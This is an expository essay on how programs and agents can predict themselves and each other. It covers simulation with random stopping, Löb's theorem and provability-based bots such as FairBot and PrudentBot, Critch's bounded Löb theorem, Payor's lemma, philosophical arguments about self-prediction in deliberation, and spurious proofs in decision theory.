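With three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others, which brings back the branching problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough in some games but not in all. In one of its examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish one of them by moving some of that player's payoff to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it doesn't know whom to punish, because player 3 may have defected first or may only have been responding to a defection by player 2.

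The solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player, itself included, and gives each simulation the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulations therefore have lower counts than the program that started them, so the tree of simulations can't be deeper than the original count. This works like a depth limit, except that the limit is random.

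Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs halt against each other with probability 1. If the programs repeat every simulation, the average running time is still infinite for small e, because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. But most of these simulations are duplicates, with the same program and the same list. If the programs store and reuse results, the average time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/e, provided that the programs' responses are quick to compute. A procedure also can't use this method to get independent samples of its own output by running itself twice on the same list, because the second run duplicates the first.

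Cooper and colleagues show that if all the players receive the same list of random numbers, an equilibrium exists for every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs that compare source code. The players have to agree on the source of random numbers and on e. Programs with slightly different values of e still halt, but the result about payoffs does not cover them.

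Without a shared list, simulation can't reach all of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If any two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does. The other two can therefore punish a defector, but only if both hire a lawyer.

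Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and decides this from a random number that stays the same in all the simulations one opponent runs. Because the other two pirates use different random numbers, each independently sees the defection with probability at most 3/4. Both hire the lawyer with probability at most 9/16. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, pirate 1 gets 14 after defecting and 10 after cooperating, or 13 on average. Overall, pirate 1 gets 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring the lawyer, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. With a shared list of random numbers, both opponents would see the same defection and could punish it together.

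The same paper rules out full cooperation among the pirates for the much broader class of programs that use the other programs only by running them. Each such program can be assigned a random level, equal to the greatest depth of its simulations. Another program can detect a deviation only if its own level is higher than the one where the deviation starts. To punish deviations at one level, the next player would therefore have to reach a higher level often enough, and so on until the levels run out. Exactly which outcomes these programs can reach without shared random numbers is still an open question.

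The pirates' difficulty does not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Each player's payoff in that game is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move, so only the probabilities of the moves matter, not whether they coincide. For all games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the full range of outcomes without a shared list.

In some other games, more samples help. In one of their two-player examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can either return $4 of the $6 or keep it all. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns the $4. Player 2 can then raise its average payoff from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, player 2 can't gain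 by keeping everything, however often it does so. The second simulation doesn't cause endless branching because player 2's program returns the $4 without simulating anyone.

### Whether the random stop predicts a different procedure

One objection to grounded simulation is that it changes the procedure being predicted. The original contrary procedure always reverses its prediction, while the grounded one sometimes returns b without predicting anything. A correct prediction for the grounded procedure may therefore not be correct for the original.

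The objection clearly applies to a fixed depth limit, where the simulated run has a different counter value from the run that started it. With a random stop, the simulated run is the same program with the same output probabilities, so the grounded procedure does predict itself. Cooper and colleagues note that their simulated programs likewise can't detect that they are being simulated. This is enough for the players in a program game, because the random stop is part of the program they submit.

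However, the prediction is correct only as a probability. Whenever the grounded contrary procedure simulates itself, it returns the opposite of the simulated digit, so the two never match, even though the simulated run and the outer run each have a 0.526 probability of outputting 1. The random stop must also apply to the outermost run. If that run always simulated and reversed the result, it would output 1 with probability 0.474, while the probability for the runs inside it would remain 0.526.

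Rearranging the equation for p gives p − r(p) = e·(b − r(p)), so the answer p differs from the original procedure's response r(p) by at most e. At e = 0.1, the contrary procedure without a stop would output 1 with probability 0.474 when given the prediction 0.526, a gap of about 0.05. The copying procedure has no gap because b is one of its fixed points.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that the answer is close to the original fixed point. Consider a procedure that copies its prediction with probability 0.95 and otherwise outputs 0. Its response map is r(p) = 0.95p, and its only correct self-prediction is p = 0. Adding a random stop with probability e = 0.1 and base action b = 1 changes the equation to p = 0.1 + 0.855p, which gives p = 0.69. The objection is right in this case, because the chain of copies is more likely to end at a random stop, which gives 1, than at the procedure's own 5 per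 cent chance of outputting 0. Reducing e to 0.01 lowers p to 0.17, and reducing it to 0.001, which requires a thousand runs on average, lowers p to 0.02.

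## Predicting one's own output by formal proof

A procedure can search for a proof of what it will output instead of running its own code. It generates candidate proofs one at a time, checks whether each is a valid proof of a statement such as "this procedure outputs 1", and acts on the result. A proof can be much shorter than the computation it describes, as with the earlier program that counts to a billion and then returns 1.

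### Provability

The proof search needs a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because any text can be encoded as a number.

Write ⊢ A when the system proves A. Write □A for the statement, made inside the system, that some number encodes a proof of A. Three rules connect them:

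- Necessitation: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. The system can repeat the check of any actual proof.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B and a proof of A together make a proof of B.
- Inner necessitation: ⊢ □A → □□A. The system can prove that necessitation works.

*Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) traces these rules to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who needed them to organise a long proof, and to Martin Löb, who simplified them. Kurt Gödel had already noted much the same properties. He proposed treating "provable" as an operator of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which is where the box symbol comes from.

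The list leaves out the rule □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"), which looks just as safe. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, to explain the problem. Suppose the hypothesis is false. The claim that if PA proves the hypothesis, then it is true would still seem to hold. But if PA could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

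### The diagonal lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, which Critch credits to Rudolf Carnap in 1934, supplies such sentences in the way that Kleene's recursion theorem supplies programs with their own text. Write ⌜A⌝ for the number that encodes A. For every formula F(n) about a number n, there is a sentence ψ such that

⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

1. Let e be the function that takes the number of a formula θ(n) and returns the number of the sentence θ(⌜θ⌝), in which θ applies to its own number. A program can compute e by editing text, so PA can express it.
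2. Let β(n) be the formula F(e(n)).
3. Let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, this is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)). By the definition of e, the number e(⌜β⌝) encodes β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ itself.

### Löb's theorem

Löb proved in 1955 that if ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A. His proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then A".

1. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), by the diagonal lemma.
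2. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → A), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), from line 2 by distribution.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by inner necessitation.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □ψ → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. ⊢ ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. ⊢ □ψ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. ⊢ A, from lines 6 and 8.

If A is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ states that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a system which proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

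The theorem is about self-fulfilling statements, which become true if someone proves them. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that the cure is bound to work. His argument assumes that the patient's beliefs follow the three rules above, but real patients' beliefs do not.

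### Solving the two test cases

Let p be the statement "the procedure outputs 1", and suppose that it outputs 0 otherwise. The copying procedure gives the equation p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies, and the contrary procedure gives p ↔ ¬p, which no sentence satisfies. If the procedures act on proofs, the equations become p ↔ □p and p ↔ ¬□p, where □p means "p is provable".

The modal fixed-point theorem covers such equations. If p occurs in a formula φ(p) only inside boxes, then there is a sentence ψ, which does not contain p, such that ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two solutions are provably equivalent.

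One can find the solution by assigning p a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □A is true there, even □⊥. Since p occurs only inside boxes, the lower levels determine its value at each level. From some level onwards the value stays the same, and this is the actual output, assuming that the system proves only true statements. If p is true at every level, the system can prove that the output is 1, and if p is false at every level, it can prove that the output is 0.

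| Procedure | Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Higher levels | Output | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: outputs 1 if it proves that it outputs 1, otherwise 0 | p ↔ □p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Copying: outputs 0 if it proves that it outputs 0, otherwise 1 | p ↔ ¬□¬p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Contrary: outputs 1 if it proves that it outputs 0, otherwise 0 | p ↔ □¬p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
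| Contrary: outputs 0 if it proves that it outputs 1, otherwise 1 | p ↔ ¬□p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The levels resemble the fixed depth limits of the previous section, where the contrary procedure alternated between 0 and 1 forever. Here the procedure settles because a box depends on all the lower levels, not just the one immediately below.

For the copying procedure in the top row, □p → p is true by definition, so Löb's theorem gives ⊢ p. The procedure finds a proof that it outputs 1, so it outputs 1. The proof method settles a case that truth alone leaves open, but the result depends on how the programmer wrote the procedure, as the second row shows. The copying procedure always returned its base action with grounded simulation, whereas with proofs it returns the output that requires a proof rather than the default.

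The contrary procedure in the third row outputs 0, and a consistent system cannot prove this. If the system had such a proof, the procedure would find it and output 1. The system could then also prove, by checking that proof, that the procedure outputs 1, so it would be inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can still work out that the procedure outputs 0. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove this too. Fenner's program that halts if it finds a proof that it never halts is the same case, with "halts" in place of "outputs 1". Some agents are deliberately designed with a similar rule, called the diagonal step, which the next section discusses.

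However, an ordinary program cannot carry out these rules as written. A search through all possible proofs ends only if it finds one, so the contrary procedure would search forever and never output its 0.

### Agents that prove things about each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids the endless search by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than as running programs. An agent cooperates if its formula is true and defects if the formula is false. The simplest example, FairBot, cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

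Two FairBots playing each other form a two-agent version of the copying procedure, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B", and both FairBots cooperate.

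Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot can cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from its own. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler agents. Suppose one agent's rule is x ↔ φ(y) and the other's is y ↔ χ(x), where x means that the first agent cooperates and y means that the second does. Substituting the second rule into the first gives x ↔ φ(χ(x)), where x occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side. By the modal fixed-point theorem, this equivalence has one solution, so the outcome is well defined and depends only on the agents' formulas.

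This holds even for the earlier pair with no consistent moves, in which Row copies its prediction of Column and Column reverses its prediction of Row. If both act on proofs instead, with defection as the default, the equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ □¬x. At level 0 both cooperate, at level 1 only Row does, and from level 2 onwards both defect. Column then defects when Row defects, contrary to its aim, because PA cannot prove that Row defects.

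FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, an agent that cooperates unconditionally. With the payoffs that Critch uses, this earns 2 where defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues improve on FairBot with PrudentBot, which requires two proofs before it cooperates:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, an agent that always defects.

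CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, so against them PrudentBot's rule reduces to FairBot's, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This condition is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

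PrudentBot needs a test involving a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent plays against the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA can prove that both opponents cooperate with the agent, so the agent has no basis for treating them differently.

No modal agent is best against every opponent. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some opponent, another modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

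Two members of the team wrote a program that computes the outcomes with a method based on these levels, and used it to check the paper's results. The program never has to carry out the agents' infinite searches. Critch and colleagues report that it is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

### Searches with a length limit

Critch (2016) limits the length of the proofs an agent considers so that the agent always halts. His FairBot_k checks every text of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two such bots defect against each other if k is too small for a proof that either cooperates. It is harder to determine what they do when k is very large.

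Critch put this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. When Critch and colleagues later presented it to about 100 graduate students and faculty members, around 95 per cent expected defection. The usual reasoning is that each bot needs a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and that this endless chain could not fit into k characters.

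The bots do cooperate, because a short proof exists that does not contain the chain. The notation □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's bounded Löb theorem applies to a computable function f that grows fast enough and a statement p(k) about a number k. If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For the bots, f(k) = k and p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". The bots' code satisfies the theorem's assumption, because it makes them cooperate whenever p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

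The proof follows the nine lines above, with a length limit attached to each box. The self-referential sentence becomes

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)),

where g(k) grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f(k). The argument first proves ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a proof of fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires writing the number k, which takes about log k characters, so the result eventually fits within g(k). Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters adds just three digits to the number.

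The agent avoids the regress by reasoning about what its own search will find without running the search inside itself. A run can include a short proof about itself, even though the step-counting argument showed that it cannot include a full simulation of itself. The self-reference in ψ replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs.

The theorem rests on four assumptions about the formal system:

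- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- It can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer.

The last assumption gives bounded versions of the two necessitation rules. Critch allows a proof of n characters to grow to E(n) characters when it is verified, as long as E applied to any multiple of log k grows more slowly than f(k). Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) is at most a constant times n, because a computer can check realistic formal proofs in linear time.

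Searching through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, which Oesterheld had raised as an argument for simulation. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Bots that try the Löb-style proof first cooperate within a fraction of a second, but the programmer must already know which proof to try. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed several open problems, including whether bots with a more general search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

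### When the default makes agents defect

Critch and colleagues compare the bounded FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD cooperates whenever its search fails, but for large k, two CUPODs defect because they find a proof that they will. This is the second row of the table above, where the default is 1 and the output is 0.

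The paper suggests that human organisations about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt policies like DUPOC's, so that what others learn about them leads to cooperation instead of defection. This is an analogy, since organisations do not decide by searching for formal proofs. The bots can still cooperate when their choices are partly random. Suppose each bot cooperates with probability q once it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Then for q of at least one half and large k, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

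The paper left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. This argument is not a proof, because the swap does not change the proof checker, and proofs about cooperation might differ in length from proofs about defection.

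In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) resolve this for a formal system in which the swap is exact. They extend PA with two constants that stand for the actions and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two searches succeed or fail together. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates at every k.

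### Checking the theory by machine

Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. They proved that if a statement has a proof of length n in their system, the system can verify this in a proof whose length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n, so they did not have to assume the much stronger linear bound. The polynomial bound is enough because the Löb argument verifies only proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough.

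Ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The bound may be far from what verification actually requires, but on its own it does not guarantee cooperation at lengths a computer could search exhaustively.

The proof of this bound takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, and the researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean checks the proofs no matter who wrote them, so a reader mainly has to trust that the definitions express what the researchers intended.

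The project also corrected an error in the 2022 paper, in which Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID is a bot that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that for large enough k it defects against every opponent. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves that conditional, because a conditional with a false first part is true. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, so Löb's theorem applies. Proofs of this kind, called spurious proofs, are also a problem for other agents that choose by proving what each action would lead to.

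### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem helps an agent prove that some search succeeds, but not that a search fails, as the bounded contrary procedure shows. Duclaux and colleagues' version, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its opponent, and cooperates if it finds one. When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, finding such a proof would make it cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. It therefore cannot find one, so it defects.

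Unlike the output of the unlimited contrary procedure, AntiBot's output can be proved in the same formal system by checking the finitely many texts that AntiBot searches, though the proof must be longer than k characters. AntiBot's own search therefore can't predict its output, but a predictor with a high enough limit can. Lewis and Richardson similarly argued that a given avoider can defeat only some predictors.

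The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is another PrudentBot, that opponent defects because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Without length limits, PrudentBot could prove this in PA+1. With a limit of k on every search, it must prove in at most k characters that another search with the same limit fails.

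Duclaux and colleagues link this to the unsolved problem in logic of how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no contradiction provable in n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least nᵋ for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if the proof they need fits within k, and otherwise defect. The 2014 result for FairBot therefore has a bounded counterpart, but it is not known whether the PrudentBot result has one when both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit.

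### Payor's lemma

The sentence ψ in Löb's proof is hard to relate to anything the agents do. Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether the theorem has a proof that doesn't use ψ. They had in mind an argument that refers to itself as a whole: "This is a proof of C. So C is provable. By assumption, C is true if it is provable. So C is true."

James Payor found a related result whose proof needs no such sentence. Critch (2023) states it in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

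1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a conditional is true if its second part is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch explains the proof, which uses neither the diagonal lemma nor inner necessitation, with an example in which x means that everyone in a group cooperates. He calls the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it provably cooperates (□x → x). The lemma assumes that the group cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy. Provable cooperation implies provable trustworthiness, which by assumption implies cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. This argument is itself a proof of trustworthiness, so the group cooperates.

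Payor's lemma does not solve the 2022 problem as stated, because it assumes more than Löb's theorem does. FairBot's definition gives □x → x, and deriving □(□x → x) → x from that requires Löb's theorem. But a programmer can write a different agent that meets the stronger assumption directly. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to construct such agents, which cooperate with one another and which defectors cannot exploit. A programmer can also write a single procedure that outputs 1 exactly when it proves "if I provably output 1, then I output 1". By the lemma, this procedure outputs 1. It must still refer to its own code, but the proof about it needs no further self-reference.

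Both results depend on proof. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that Löb's theorem fails if probabilistic belief replaces provability, and asks whether Payor's lemma could still support cooperation between agents that are only fairly sure the others will cooperate.

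## Whether an agent can know its choice before making it

The copying procedure that searches for proofs learns what it will output before it outputs it. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can know what they will choose while they are still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the options under consideration. Isaac Levi defended the same view, now known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. It rules out even a rough estimate, such as "I will probably take the job", while the person is still deciding.

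### The betting argument

The best-known argument for the thesis treats a degree of belief as a willingness to bet.

1. Someone who gives a statement probability p will pay up to p dollars for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and proportionally more for larger bets.
2. If the statement is "I will take option A" and the person is still choosing, they can make it true by taking A.
3. Whether they accept the bet therefore depends on how much they would gain by winning it and on how good A already is, not on how likely A is.
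4. So no betting price expresses a probability for A, and the person has no such probability.

Suppose a person can take either a $10 bill or a $5 bill. They would not pay 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if they take the $5, because winning it would leave them with $5.90 instead of $10. Step 1 then implies that their probability of taking the $5 is at most 10 per cent. But they would pay $10 for a bet that returns $20 if they take the $5, because winning it would leave them with $15. Step 1 now implies that the same probability is at least 50 per cent, which contradicts the first result.

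James Joyce replied in 2002 that the argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In the example, the $20 bet makes the worse option the better one. Accepting it shows what the person will do once they have the bet, not what they expected to do before anyone offered it. This diagnosis seems right, and it leaves the thesis without support from the betting argument.

Spohn and Levi also argued that probabilities for one's own options would be useless, since being likely doesn't make an option better. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek reached the same conclusion in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction also has an odd consequence. A woman who nearly always orders fish can be 95 per cent sure on Monday that she will order it on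 Friday. If the thesis is right, she must give up that estimate when she starts to choose, while her husband can remain 95 per cent sure as she reads the menu.

Some theories do use an agent's probabilities for its own options. Causal decision theory recommends the option whose effects are best by the agent's own lights, and its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) discusses a standard example in which a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has very reliably predicted the traveller's choice and is waiting in the predicted city. The more strongly the traveller expects to go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. If the traveller notices that they are following the theory's advice, the advice changes, so the theory behaves like the contrary procedure. If a fairy godmother has instead left a cake in the predicted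 city, the theory recommends whichever city the traveller already expects to visit, like the copying procedure. Gallow regards both results as faults in the theory, because a permitted option shouldn't stop being permitted when someone takes it.

### Being certain and still having to decide

A weaker version of the thesis allows estimates but rules out certainty. Hieronymi argues against this version too in *Decision and Prediction*, a 2026 handout from the Aristotelian Society. Whether I will lose a match is a separate question from whether to lose it. Evidence about my form bears on whether I will lose, and answering that question gives me a belief. The advantages of losing bear on whether to lose, and answering that question gives me an intention.

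Hieronymi illustrates the difference with neuroscientists who implant a chip in someone's brain and announce that the chip will make that person decide to take a walk at lunchtime. The person may believe this completely, but the belief doesn't make them walk. To walk intentionally, they still have to decide to.

Being certain of a decision in advance therefore doesn't replace making it, and Hieronymi argues that certainty doesn't prevent someone from making it either. Suppose a close friend predicts how someone will settle a difficult question, and the person fully believes the prediction but can't yet see the reasons that will convince them. They still have to work through the question, and as they do, they may become even more confident that the friend was right.

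Opponents reply that anyone who is deciding must regard the future as open. Hieronymi answers that "open" need only mean that the outcome depends on the decision. An outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision, if the decision is certain too. Deliberating about whether one will eventually die is pointless because no effort will change the outcome, not because the outcome is certain.

These examples mostly concern people who expect to do what they think best. Gallow considers someone who can take $1 or $100. A reliable oracle who can see the future tells them that they will take the $1. Gallow says they should take the $100. Leaning towards the $100 gives them evidence that the oracle was wrong or that they misremember what it said, so they should stop relying on the prophecy as they deliberate. This advice is good even if the oracle was right and they won't follow it.

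Gallow contrasts this with a rule Stern proposed, which keeps the prophecy fixed while the agent compares its options. If the prophecy is that the agent will take the $100, the agent can evaluate the $1 option only by considering what would happen if it took only the $1 and also took only the $100. This is impossible, so the $1 option has no clear value and the agent can't use the rule to conclude that it is worse.

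Gallow's solution works only if the prophecy could be false. But an agent that has proved what it will do, in a system it trusts completely, can't treat its own deliberation as evidence against the proof. To assess the other option, it has to assume something it has proved false.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and only the amount of money it gets matters. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so U always equals A. The agent knows its own source code and that of its environment.

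In the version described in *Embedded Agency*, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Such a proof can exist even though $10 is more than $5.

However, a conditional in ordinary logic is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true because A is not 10. Let X be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

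1. Suppose X is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of X is then true because U is 5, and the second half is true because A is not 10.
3. The formal system can work this out from the source code, so ⊢ □X → X.
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ X. The agent finds a proof of X and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. It validly shows that an action has a bad outcome, but its conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the agent takes the $5 whenever its search is long enough to find the proof.

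The agent is the copying procedure. The first half of X is true whatever the agent does, and the second half is false only if it takes the $10. So X is equivalent to "the agent takes the $5", and the agent takes the $5 if it proves that it will. By Löb's theorem, it therefore takes the $5, the output that requires a proof, rather than the default, as the earlier copying procedures did.

People can also make absurd predictions about options they know they won't take. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who is sure of taking the $10 and thinks, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." The prediction is harmless because the person still takes the better option. The formal agent makes the same kind of absurd prediction about the better option and so rejects it.

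Adding a little uncertainty about the action does not reliably solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to go badly because a damaged agent would do other harmful things. This estimate is well defined, but it is not a good reason to keep turning left.

### Why the order of the proof search matters

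The agent above treats its two options differently, because it takes the $5 only after finding a proof and takes the $10 by default. A fairer design looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the higher value. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it quickly proves that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10.

This success depends on the environment being simple. The online post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers an environment that carries out a long calculation before paying the $10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which inspired many of these agents.) The natural proof that taking the $10 is better has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip the calculation because it concerns an action the agent doesn't take, so it may now be shorter.

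The post also describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program, checks them, and acts on the valid ones. If the program searches only for proofs that favour the $5, Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find a valid one, so checking doesn't protect the agent.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out how search order matters for an agent that can use an oracle to check whether any statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible values in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for taking the $5 and 0 first for taking the $10.

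1. Suppose the system proves that A = 5. It then also proves that A is not 10, and therefore that if A = 10 then U = 0.
2. The agent records 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so it takes the $5.
3. The system can prove steps 1 and 2, so ⊢ □(A = 5) → A = 5, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ A = 5.

The same argument doesn't work for the $10. To show that the agent takes it, the system would have to show that "if A = 10 then U = 0" has no proof, but it can't show that any statement is unprovable without proving its own consistency.

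Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action in every environment of this type. The agent must start with the highest possible value for every action. In the example, it would first look for a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, it could also prove this conditional, and the agent would take the $10. A sound system proves only true statements, so it can't prove that the agent rejects the $10.

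### Nesov's diagonal step

An explicit rule can give the same protection. Before comparing its options, the agent checks for each action whether its formal system proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This rule is the diagonal step, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. People who use it often call it "playing chicken with the universe".

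Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, applies the diagonal method to Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1,000. A large box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only the large box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take only the large box or both boxes. Some philosophers say that it should take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the large box contains. Others say that it should take only the large box, because agents who do so get the million.

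Nesov's version has no separate predictor. The program that represents the world runs the agent's code once to fill the boxes and once to find out what the agent takes. The agent is deterministic, so the two runs always agree. Write A = 1 for taking the large box alone and A = 2 for taking both. Two statements then follow from the world program, whatever the agent's code is:

- if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000;
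- if A = 2, then U = 1,000.

An agent that compares these two statements takes only the large box. But an agent that came across the statement "if A = 1 then U = 0" first would take both boxes, which would make the statement true.

Suppose the agent has a provability oracle and uses the diagonal step. If its system S proved that A = 1 leads to 0, then S would also prove that A is not 1, because it already proves that A = 1 leads to 1,000,000. The diagonal step would then make the agent choose A = 1, so S would have proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound. The same argument applies to A = 2, so the agent finds only the two correct values and takes the large box alone.

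The diagonal step makes the agent act against any proof about its own action. As with the earlier contrary procedure, a sound system therefore contains no such proof, but anyone who accepts that S is sound can still work out that A = 1.

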